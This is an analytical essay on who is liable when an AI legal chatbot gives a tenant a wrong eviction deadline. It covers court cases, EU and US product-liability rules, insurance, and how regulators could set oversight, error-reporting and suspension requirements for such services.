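Companies usually warn users in a chatbot's terms of service not to treat its answers as professional advice. Many also cap their liability at a small sum, often close to what the customer paid. If the tenant used a free chatbot, the cap could leave her with almost nothing even if she won. The company can also use the warning as evidence that she should not have relied on the answer. In 2025, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because ChatGPT had displayed a warning to its user that it could be wrong.

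California courts don't enforce every such clause. In 1963, the state's supreme court refused to let a hospital make patients give up the right to sue for negligence, because patients need hospitals and can't bargain over the terms. The tenant could argue that legal help in an eviction is just as essential. A provider could answer that she was free to use the court's self-help page. California forbids lawyers to limit their malpractice liability to clients in advance, so a lawyer couldn't rely on such a clause.

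A disclaimer can also be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. Curtis-Ives (2026) notes in *ChatGPT on trial* that Nippon Life treats OpenAI's October 2025 ban on tailored legal advice as evidence that the company knew people were using ChatGPT as a lawyer.

A German court gave even less weight to the user's ability to check. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* describes a May 2026 ruling by the Munich I District Court. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court found that the summary made claims that appeared in none of the sources, and that Google was directly responsible for them. It considered the links to the sources irrelevant because the summary read as a complete answer and gave users no reason to check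 it.

The ruling is provisional and concerns a company's reputation, not advice. The publishers had also never agreed to Google's terms, unlike a tenant who signs up for a chatbot. TCI Law suggests that a prominent warning at the top of the summary might help Google in future cases. For legal questions, Google currently ends the summary with a line of small gray text telling users to consult a professional.

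### The charity that offered the chatbot

If the tenant used the chatbot on a housing charity's website, the charity is the deployer. The best-known decision on a deployer's liability is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied within days. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, ruled out applications after travel.

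The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The tenant would have to prove that:

1. the charity owed her a duty of care
2. its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
3. it made the statement negligently
4. she reasonably relied on it
5. her reliance caused her loss

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A chatbot is part of the company's website, and customers have no reason to check one part against another. California has since passed a law, in effect since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

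The reasoning would help the tenant with the first four elements, especially if the charity had invited tenants to use the chatbot and never tested its deadlines. But a decision by a Canadian small claims tribunal doesn't bind courts in California, or even in Canada. Air Canada also knew its own fares better than anyone, while a charity only passes on the court's rules. The case shows little about terms of service, because Air Canada relied on its contract without giving the tribunal a copy.

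The fifth element was easy for Moffatt to prove. The tribunal awarded the difference between what the flights cost and what they should have cost, which was C$650.88, plus interest and fees. The tenant's loss is much harder to prove, because she might have lost her home even if she had filed on time.

### A lawyer who put their name to the service

If the charity named a lawyer as responsible for the chatbot, the tenant could sue the lawyer for malpractice. She would have to prove that the lawyer owed her a professional duty, normally because she was a client, that the lawyer fell below the standard of a reasonably competent one, that this changed the result, and how much she lost.

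Missing a filing deadline is about as clear a breach as a lawyer can commit. The lawyer's better defense is that the tenant was never a client, because a lawyer who only tested the software and read a sample of its drafts may never have heard of her. Regulators can settle this in advance, as England's regulator did when it made named solicitors responsible for all of Garfield.Law's outputs.

California courts still require her to prove that she would probably have done better if she had filed on time, so the malpractice trial must also decide how the eviction case would have ended. Suppose she would have had a 40% chance of keeping her home. She recovers nothing, because she would probably have lost anyway. If 1,000 tenants in her position missed the deadline, about 400 would lose homes they would otherwise have kept, and none could prove it.

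English courts can instead award damages for the lost chance of winning. In *Kitchen v Royal Air Force Association* (1958), solicitors let the time limit for a widow's claim run out, and the court awarded her £2,000, two-thirds of what the claim could have been worth. On that approach, the tenant would get 40% of her $12,000, or $4,800.

### The company that built the chatbot

If the tenant used a general chatbot directly, she could sue only the provider, because no charity or lawyer was involved. She could claim negligence, but American courts usually don't allow such claims for purely financial loss unless the parties have a special relationship. The rule keeps one careless act from creating unlimited claims.

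One of the exceptions fits the tenant's case surprisingly well. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a California notary without a law license drafted a will and had it witnessed improperly, so the dead man's sister received only an eighth of the estate instead of all of it. The California Supreme Court held the notary liable to her, partly because the harm was foreseeable, and noted that he had been practicing law illegally. A provider would object that the notary wrote one will for one known family, while a chatbot answers millions of strangers. The tenant could reply that the chatbot was also responding to one particular person, about her own papers.

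If she gets past that rule, the court must decide how careful the provider had to be. It could hold the provider to the same standard as a lawyer. In *Bowers v. Transamerica Title* (1983), a company's unlicensed employee prepared the documents for a property sale, and the Washington Supreme Court held that someone who practices law without a license owes the same duties as a lawyer. By this standard, giving the wrong deadline is probably negligent, however good the chatbot usually is.

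The other option is to ask what a reasonable AI company would do, such as testing the system on common deadlines, updating it when the law changes and warning users about known weaknesses. A company that did all this may have been careful enough even if its system still got one deadline in 1,000 wrong, and it would then owe the tenant nothing. The choice of standard could decide her case, and American courts have not settled which one applies to chatbots.

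Under US product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every precaution, but claims about design and warnings often resemble negligence claims. The tenant would first have to show that the chatbot's answer counts as a product.

Courts have long separated products from the information in them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell ill and needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court ruled that the book's content was not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A calculated deadline is arguably closer to a chart than to an essay. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather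 than the ideas expressed in it.

Even if the tenant won that argument, she would probably lose on damages. American product liability law covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but generally not losses that are only financial.

### What the DoNotPay order adds

A regulator can act without proving that any customer lost a case. The FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer," of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company had also hired no attorneys to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC also challenged other claims, including that the service could find legal violations on a small business's website from just an email address.

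The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

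The order makes untested claims of lawyer-level quality risky, which is useful because customers can't judge that quality themselves. But it regulates the advertising more than the advice. A company can comply by testing its product or, much more cheaply, by dropping the claim. If no one claimed that the tenant's chatbot was as good as a lawyer, the order's reasoning gives her little help.

### When an insurer pays

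If the charity has no money, the tenant needs its insurer to pay. In most states she can't sue the insurer until she has won a judgment against the charity, and she must also show that the policy covers the mistake. An ordinary general liability policy mostly covers injuries and damaged property, such as injuries to a visitor who slips on the stairs. The charity would normally need a professional liability policy to cover bad advice, and even that may exclude AI.

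Insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business with such an exclusion may have only its own funds to pay claims. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a formal model of liability for AI-assisted professional work, Bauer's (2026) calculations put those funds at 15% of the previous insurance limit.

Having a lawyer doesn't guarantee insurance either, because most American states, including California, don't require lawyers to carry malpractice coverage. California does require a $25,000 bond from individual nonlawyers who help people prepare eviction papers for pay, and a customer harmed by their incompetence can claim against it. The requirement was written for people and small offices, but it shows that a state can secure some compensation for people harmed by low-cost help without requiring the helper to have a law license.

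Requiring insurance could compensate victims and also lead insurers to check the chatbot on customers' behalf, which nobody does without coverage. An insurer that expects claims has a reason to ask how often the chatbot gets deadlines wrong and to charge more if nobody has tested it. Regulators don't always require coverage. Utah's agreement on AI prescription renewals, for example, doesn't require malpractice insurance.

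### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. American courts still disagree on whether software is a product. Under the directive, an AI provider counts as the manufacturer of its system and can be liable even if it wasn't careless. So can a company that sells someone else's chatbot under its own name. The directive also covers free commercial services, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

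Member states must bring the new rules into national law by December 9, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) clarifies that the rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8. A chatbot already on the market by then stays under the old rules until a substantial modification, such as a major update that changes its risks, makes it a new product.

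Suppose the woman in Munich asks her chatbot how long she has to answer a lawsuit from her landlord in Kraków. It gives her a date a week too late, and she loses by default. The new rules would help her in several ways if they covered this kind of loss.

She would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, and terms of service can't exclude this liability. The fact that a later model gets the date right isn't enough to prove that the earlier one was defective.

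The provider has most of the evidence, so once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order it to disclose what is relevant. She might ask for the record of her conversation, the version that answered her, and any tests on Polish court procedure. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the provider doesn't comply with the order, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

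If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states may remove this defense for some products. She could receive less compensation if she was careless, for example by ignoring a court letter that gave the right date.

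The provider's best argument about the product itself is that its chatbot only gave her information, which is not a product under the directive. In *Krone*, decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, although the reader could still bring a claim based on fault.

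The court reasoned that the horseradish advice was separate from the newspaper's own characteristics. It is hard to say the same of a chatbot's answers, because producing them is what the software does. The new directive also holds a manufacturer responsible when it designs a product that can behave in unexpected ways. It would therefore be reasonable to treat a wrong answer as a defect in the software, but the exclusion of information could still lead to the opposite result.

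### Does the directive cover lost money?

The woman's bigger problem is that the directive doesn't cover her kind of loss. It compensates only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It explicitly excludes *pure economic loss*, which is financial loss that doesn't result from any of these.

| What the missed deadline costs her | Does the directive cover it? |
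|---|---|
| Moving costs and higher rent | No |
| A money claim against the landlord that she can no longer bring | No |
| Distress without a medical condition | No |
| Medically recognized depression, including treatment and lost income | Yes, if the defect caused it |
| Furniture ruined during the eviction | Possibly, but the causal link is weak |

So the directive doesn't cover the usual result of bad legal advice. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose, costing one user €5,000 in hospital bills and lost wages, and a legal chatbot gives the wrong deadline, costing another user €5,000 in rent. Only the first user can claim under the directive, even if both providers made equally bad software. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same gap for AI agents that handle money. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their bank login would bear the resulting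 losses.

The woman can still sue under national law. German negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss either, so she would probably rely on her contract with the provider. Under German law, standard terms can't exclude liability for gross negligence, but she would have to prove her case without the directive's presumptions.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made that somewhat easier. It covered fault-based claims under national law, including those for financial loss where that law allowed them. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. But its rules on disclosing evidence covered only high-risk systems, which consumer legal chatbots generally aren't.

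The Commission dropped the proposal in February 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from an October debate that the European Parliament is divided over bringing it back. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. Arba Kokalari, from the center-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act doesn't give the woman in Munich a right to damages.

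### How large a penalty would be useful?

A charity that buys an AI service could try to fix the problem by contract. For example, the provider could promise that it has people who can catch the AI's mistakes, and agree to pay a set sum if the work fails. Bauer models how large that sum must be to make the promise believable, and how much of it courts will enforce. The model covers penalties that businesses agree between themselves, not regulators' fines.

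The customer can't see whether the provider really keeps competent reviewers, so the payment has to prove it. Let *v* be the customer's loss when the work fails, and *θ* the chance that the customer can prove the failure. A promised payment *L* makes the customer whole on average only if:

*L* × *θ* ≥ *v*, or *L* ≥ *v* / *θ*

The payment also can't exceed what the provider can pay or what courts will enforce. If courts enforce payments of at most *m* times the loss, the promise works only if *m* is at least 1/*θ*.

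In Bauer's calculations, a customer can prove a failure in a small legal matter 80% of the time at best. The chance falls when the reviewer uses the same AI model as the writer, because both miss the same errors. If using the same model hides 40% of the failures, the chance is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. A provider that pays only the actual loss then returns an average of 48 cents for each dollar lost. To cover the full loss on average, it must promise to pay about 2.1 times the loss.

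American courts generally don't enforce agreed penalties much above the expected or actual loss, so *m* is about 1 and the promise fails. Since 2015, English courts have allowed larger penalties if they protect a legitimate interest and aren't out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes English courts would accept maintaining human reviewers as such an interest, but only where the promise would work at the multiple the market expects.

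This makes the limit depend on expectations. Let *F*(*m*) be the share of cases in which a promise works if people expect courts to enforce *m* times the loss. For England, Bauer sets the highest enforceable multiple at 4, based on a case in which the courts accepted a default interest rate four times the normal one. The next expected multiple is then:

1 + 3 × *F*(*m*)

If people expect a multiple above about 1.77, more promises work, courts enforce more of them, and the expected multiple rises toward 4. If they expect less, the multiple falls to 1 and the promises stop working. Losing insurance for long enough can cause this fall, because courts see nothing to protect when providers can't pay. In one of Bauer's simulations, providers can pay only 1.5 times the loss for 20 periods. The expected multiple falls below 1.77 by the third period and doesn't recover when the insurance returns.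 Losing insurance for one period has no lasting effect.

The first step is persuasive, because when many failures go unproved and providers pay only for proven losses, customers are undercompensated and providers have too little reason to maintain oversight. The rest is much more speculative. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human backup as a legitimate interest, and took the model's values from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from contracts. With other plausible values, the threshold of 1.77 could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.2.

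The proof checker Lean has verified part of the mathematics, which shows that those results follow from the assumptions but not that courts behave as assumed. Businesses can also avoid the limit by writing the payment as a price reduction instead of a penalty, as Bauer acknowledges. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and so has some interest in the subject.

The model also excludes work that someone can check definitively, such as the tenant's deadline. Anyone with a court calendar can prove that the date was wrong. But the tenant would have difficulty proving what she lost because of the error, and she has no power to negotiate a penalty with a chatbot company.

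### Would strict liability end cheap services?

Legislators could make providers pay for harm caused by wrong answers, including financial loss, even if the providers had been careful. This would be a broader form of *strict liability* than EU or American product rules provide. The tenant would not have to argue about the standard of care. The main objection is that providers of free and cheap services couldn't afford it.

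Whether that is true depends on the kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that an answer contains the mistake, *h* the share of those mistakes that change the result, and *D* the average loss when they do. The expected compensation per user is:

*p* × *h* × *D*

The table uses the tenant's $12,000 loss and assumes that 30% of the mistakes change the result. The error rates are invented.

| Mistake | Chance per user | Expected compensation per user |
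|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline, tested software | 0.05% | $1.80 |
| Wrong deadline, untested chatbot | 0.5% | $18 |
| Missed defense | 15% | $540 |

A service could cover $1.80 with a small fee or a donation, so strict liability for deadlines probably wouldn't end deadline calculators. It would also push providers toward the tested software, which is the purpose of the rule. Strict liability for every missed defense could end cheap general advice, because the $540 cost, before any other expenses, is more than half of the $1,000 that Juan Carlos Cruz Mora paid a lawyer for his eviction case.

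A stronger version of the objection is that strict liability would make a provider pay for the tenants it harms but give it nothing for those it helps. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 tenants would miss their deadline without a chatbot, and that only five miss it with one. The provider would have to compensate those five, and if the payments made it close, 300 tenants would miss their deadlines instead of five. A court could refuse compensation to tenants who would have missed the deadline anyway, but that would bring back the kind of dispute about causation that strict liability was supposed to simplify.

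Providers would pay less than the table suggests, because many people never find out that an answer was wrong. This weakens the claim that liability would bankrupt providers, but it also reduces their incentive to improve. Users have the most trouble noticing missed defenses, so even a very strict rule would leave many of these users uncompensated. A missed deadline is the best candidate for strict liability because the user finds out, anyone can check the correct date, and software can get it right at low cost.

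A provider could still avoid such a rule by refusing to state deadlines. The tenant would then have to count the court days herself, and if she made the same mistake, she would have nobody to claim against.

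## What minimum oversight should such a deployment have?

Liability rules compensate people only after a mistake, and often they fail to do even that. A charity that wants to put a chatbot on its website, or a regulator considering whether to allow it, has to decide beforehand how much checking is enough. The answer depends heavily on what they compare the chatbot with.

### Better than a lawyer, or better than nothing?

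Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of tenants with a lawyer suffer a harmful mistake in their eviction case, compared with 15% of those who use the charity's chatbot and 30% of those who have no help. The chatbot would fail a test that required it to do as well as a lawyer, but easily pass one that required it to do better than no help.

Utah's regulatory sandbox used the easier test: "is this better than the absolute nothing that people currently have available to them?" The wording comes from Nathanael Player, who directs the self-help center of Utah's courts, quoted in Butler (2026), *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations*. Markovich (2026), in *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, also favors comparing AI tools with no assistance.

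The best argument for this test is that it is based on what happens to the tenant. If she can't get a lawyer, banning the chatbot raises her risk of a harmful mistake from 15% to 30%. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for regulators, draws the same principle from *Johnson v. Avery* (1969). In that case, the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on prisoners helping each other with legal work because the state offered them no real alternative.

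The best argument for comparing AI with a competent professional, rather than with no help at all, is that users would often have had other help. Graciela Dela Torre had a lawyer before she turned to ChatGPT, and other people would have called legal aid or read the court's self-help page. Users also can't judge the answers, so they may rely on a chatbot as they would on a lawyer. And a provider that only has to beat a 30% error rate has no reason to reduce its own from 15% to 5%. Bednarz and colleagues themselves relay a warning that poor people could end up with an inferior tier of legal help.

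A provider needs more evidence to rule out a lower error rate. If a lawyer read a random sample of drafts and found no harmful mistakes, nine drafts would be enough to rule out an error rate of 30% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5% or more would take 59 drafts.

For deciding whether to allow a service, the better baseline seems to be what its users would otherwise have, provided that somebody measures it. For many people that is now a general chatbot, so the required standard should rise as chatbots improve. The professional standard makes more sense for judging a provider's advertising claims, and for tasks where matching a lawyer is easy, such as calculating a deadline.

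### What courts and reformers have proposed

Butler describes three options for state courts. They could change their rules on the unauthorized practice of law to permit legal AI tools that meet certain conditions, test the tools in a sandbox, or apply the rules only to humans. These options come from an earlier white paper, the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), which includes model text for the first.

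Under that text, a provider must register every year, tell users that no attorney provides the service, protect their data and give them a way to report errors. It must also take "reasonable measures" to test accuracy, either by having lawyers regularly review the output or by running and documenting its own quality checks. It cannot limit its liability. The regulator can audit and suspend providers. But the rule exempts general-purpose models that aren't marketed as legal tools, including the chatbots that many people use instead.

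Colorado's nonprosecution policy, which Bednarz and colleagues reprint, is stricter about who does the checking. It requires a lawyer, who can either supervise the work or serve as a compliance officer who enforces quality checks. It doesn't cover cases that could end in imprisonment (except evictions) or cases about a child's safety or custody. A provider also loses its protection if its service causes someone to lose a legal right and the provider took no reasonable steps to warn them of the risk. After workshops with regulators and companies, Bednarz and colleagues added several options that Colorado's policy lacks, including insurance, referral to a person and a plan for closing a service down.

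A working group of the Utah Supreme Court (2026) would require much less. Its draft rule permits any legal AI tool that displays warnings that it is not a lawyer, that what users tell it is not confidential, and that it can make mistakes. The group had not decided whether to also require a lawyer's involvement. It reasonably considers vetting and auditing companies expensive, but warnings don't make the tool's answers more accurate. The group also concedes that people who represent themselves may not be able to afford a lawsuit when the tool harms them.

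None of these three sets an error rate that a tool must stay below.

### Testing whether a reviewer can review

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a person officially supervises an AI but can't exercise independent judgment in practice. They argue that organizations should test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and backing to do the job, instead of treating the presence of a human as evidence of oversight.

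One proposal is to track the average review time per case, the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often reviewers overrule the AI or escalate a case. It also calls for organizations to set a minimum time for safety-critical reviews and name someone responsible for the whole system. A high approval rate proves little, because reviewers approve nearly everything both when the AI is excellent and when they have stopped paying attention.

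The charity could test its volunteer by having a lawyer prepare 20 drafts, ten with contradictory dates and ten that leave out a good defense, and mixing them in with the real ones. Suppose the volunteer catches eight of the contradictions and one of the omissions. The sample is too small for exact rates, but it clearly shows that his review protects tenants against contradictory dates and hardly at all against missing defenses. The charity can then keep him for checking facts and stop telling tenants that a human has reviewed the legal argument.

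The test still needs an expert, but only once for many reviewers. It can't measure how well reviewers catch errors that the expert didn't think to plant. Kasneci and Kasneci present their measures as illustrations that nobody has yet validated across fields, and let each organization set its own pass marks.

### What each requirement prevents and costs

**The service should have a limited task.** One that handles only evictions in one state is much easier to test than one that answers anything, and it can ask for the facts that matter. Bednarz and colleagues mention a family law chatbot that had no access to the facts of a user's case and was accurate only 60% of the time, too unreliable to deploy. But a narrow service doesn't help people with other problems. Some of Colorado's drafters opposed excluding criminal and custody cases because so many people in them have no lawyer.

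**Testing in the jurisdiction served** catches outdated rules and answers based on another state's law. At an hour per draft and $150 an hour, having a lawyer read 300 drafts costs $45,000, so small services may have to share the expense. Some workshop participants wanted a tool that works well in one state to face fewer hurdles in the next. Fewer hurdles are reasonable for data security, but a tool's good results on Colorado evictions are weak evidence of how it will handle California ones.

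The service must have **a named responsible party** who can switch it off. Without one, a known error may continue because fixing it is nobody's job. It is less clear whether this person must be a lawyer. Regulators at the workshops largely wanted expert involvement, but participants also pointed out that requiring a lawyer raises prices and doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Colorado, a lawyer who takes the role may be at risk under the ethics rules, which the policy doesn't change. A housing charity could reasonably name its director, if the director can call a lawyer.

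**Referral when the system is unsure.** This helps with unusual cases and shaky answers, but not with confident mistakes. It also costs lawyers' time.

Outside experts should audit the system on cases they choose themselves, because a provider may test it only on easy cases or with another AI that has the same blind spots. A regulator would need many staff to do this. In Utah, the working group concluded that two employees were not enough to run the legal sandbox. The state's separate AI office has a staff of five and has regulated only three companies since 2024. At that ratio, 30 companies would need 50 staff. It would be cheaper to make each provider pay independent lawyers to read a random sample of its system's work and send the results to the regulator.

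**Error reporting.** A complaint form costs little and can stop the same mistake from hurting the next user. But the Utah group warns against concluding much from an absence of data, so providers should also report errors that their staff, auditors or the courts find. They should include near misses, such as a wrong deadline that a clerk caught in time. Providers may resist because a report can become evidence in a lawsuit.

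**Notice to past users.** Correcting the software doesn't help a tenant who already has the wrong date. The National Center for State Courts' model rule doesn't require notice. The FTC made DoNotPay notify past subscribers about its advertising, but not about particular wrong answers. When the error is in an eviction deadline, notice within a day could let some tenants file on time and others ask the court to cancel a default judgment. To send notice, the provider must keep contact details and a record of who received which answer. These records create a privacy risk, because a landlord might be able to obtain them in court.

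People who run a service have reasons to keep it going, so they should decide in advance what would suspend it. For example, auditors might read 100 random drafts a month and suspend the service if they find four or more with harmful errors. If the true error rate is 1%, this rule would wrongly suspend the service in about 2% of months. At 5%, it would suspend the service in about 74% of months. A lower threshold would stop bad services sooner but also interrupt more good ones.

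Workshop participants also wanted providers to have a chance to fix a problem before facing prosecution. That is fair for a badly worded disclaimer. But a service that gives wrong deadlines should stop giving them on the day the error is found, even if the provider gets a month to repair the service. A suspension can leave tenants with half-finished drafts, so the provider needs to give them their documents and tell them where else to get help.

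### An example with numbers

How much a requirement is worth depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether anyone can undo the damage. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that an irreversible mistake costs a tenant $12,000 and a reversible one costs $1,000 in time and fees. Let *e* be the share of users whom the AI's mistakes harm, and *s* the share of those mistakes that are irreversible. The expected harm per user from unreviewed AI is:

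*e* × [12,000 × *s* + 1,000 × (1 − *s*)] = *e* × (1,000 + 11,000 × *s*)

Without help, 30% of tenants make a harmful mistake, and half of those mistakes are irreversible. The expected harm per tenant is 0.3 × $6,500, or $1,950. The irreversible share may be different with AI, because a tenant who does nothing gets a default judgment, which a court can sometimes cancel, but one who follows bad advice may sign a settlement that permanently gives up her defenses.

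With referral, the AI sends 20% of users to a lawyer, who spends $300 worth of time on each. That comes to $60 per user of the service. Suppose the referred users include half of those whom the AI would have harmed, and that the lawyer prevents all of those mistakes. The expected cost per user is then:

½ × *e* × (1,000 + 11,000 × *s*) + 60

| Users harmed by AI errors | Irreversible share of AI errors | No help | Unreviewed AI | AI with referral |
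|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | $1,950 | **$42** | $81 |
| 2% | 90% | $1,950 | $218 | **$169** |
| 10% | 10% | $1,950 | $210 | **$165** |
| 10% | 90% | $1,950 | $1,090 | **$605** |
| 40% | 10% | $1,950 | $840 | **$480** |
| 40% | 90% | **$1,950** | $4,360 | $2,240 |

*The best option in each row is in bold.*

Referral costs $60 and prevents half of the expected harm from unreviewed AI, so it is worth its price once that harm exceeds $120. If half of the AI's mistakes are irreversible, the harm reaches $120 at an error rate of about 1.8%. Unreviewed AI becomes worse than no help at an error rate of 30%, and AI with referral does at about 58%.

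If 90% of the mistakes are irreversible, those last two limits fall to about 18% and 35%. If only 10% are irreversible, even unreviewed AI would have to harm 93% of its users before they were better off without it. Reversibility can therefore matter as much as accuracy. A charity that can't make its chatbot more accurate could still reduce the harm by not using it for settlements.

The example assumes that a lawyer is available. Suppose instead that the AI refers 20% of users without giving them its answer, and no lawyer takes their cases. If the AI's error rate is 10% and half of its errors are irreversible, leaving the referred users without help adds 0.2 × $1,950, or $390, and the remaining errors add $325. The total of $715 exceeds the $650 from unreviewed AI, even though the AI withheld half of its harmful answers, because those answers would have harmed 25% of the referred users, while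 having no help harms 30%. If no lawyer is available, the AI should give these users its answer with a clear warning, unless its answers in such cases are worse than no help.

These averages don't show that some of the people the AI harms would have managed well on their own. The example also leaves out costs to landlords and courts.

### When to refuse

A regulator should refuse a service that leaves its users worse off than their realistic alternatives would. It should also refuse, for now, a service whose error rate nobody can estimate, because without an estimate it can't tell which row of the table applies. A small trial in which a lawyer reads every draft before the tenant uses it could provide the estimate. If no expert in the relevant law is available for such a trial, the service should only help people find and read official information.

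A regulator could refuse only part of the service. For example, it could forbid the AI from drafting settlements or releases, which a tenant may not be able to undo, but still let the AI help her fill in the court's form.

The main objection is that people who can't use the charity's chatbot will ask a general one. Some workshop participants argued that if regulators won't prosecute OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for unauthorized practice, they shouldn't pursue smaller providers either. The objection is strong when the refused tool is better than the general chatbot, which a regulator can test by asking both the same local questions.

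But being safer than the general chatbot is not always enough, because official approval may also attract people who would have found better help. Suppose 1,000 tenants would use an approved tool. Without it, 700 would ask a general chatbot, which harms 20% of its users, and 300 would go to legal aid, which harms 5%. That makes 155 harmed tenants (140 + 15). A tool that harms 18% of its users is safer than the chatbot but would harm 180. It would have to harm fewer than 15.5% to improve on the current situation. The charity could also reduce the problem by offering the tool only to people whom legal aid has turned away.

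The objection also shows a weakness in the National Center for State Courts' model rule, which exempts general chatbots. Regulators can't have a general chatbot tested on every legal question, but they could have it tested on a few common ones where the right answer is clear and a mistake could do serious harm. In California, they could start by checking whether it still gives tenants the old five-day deadline.
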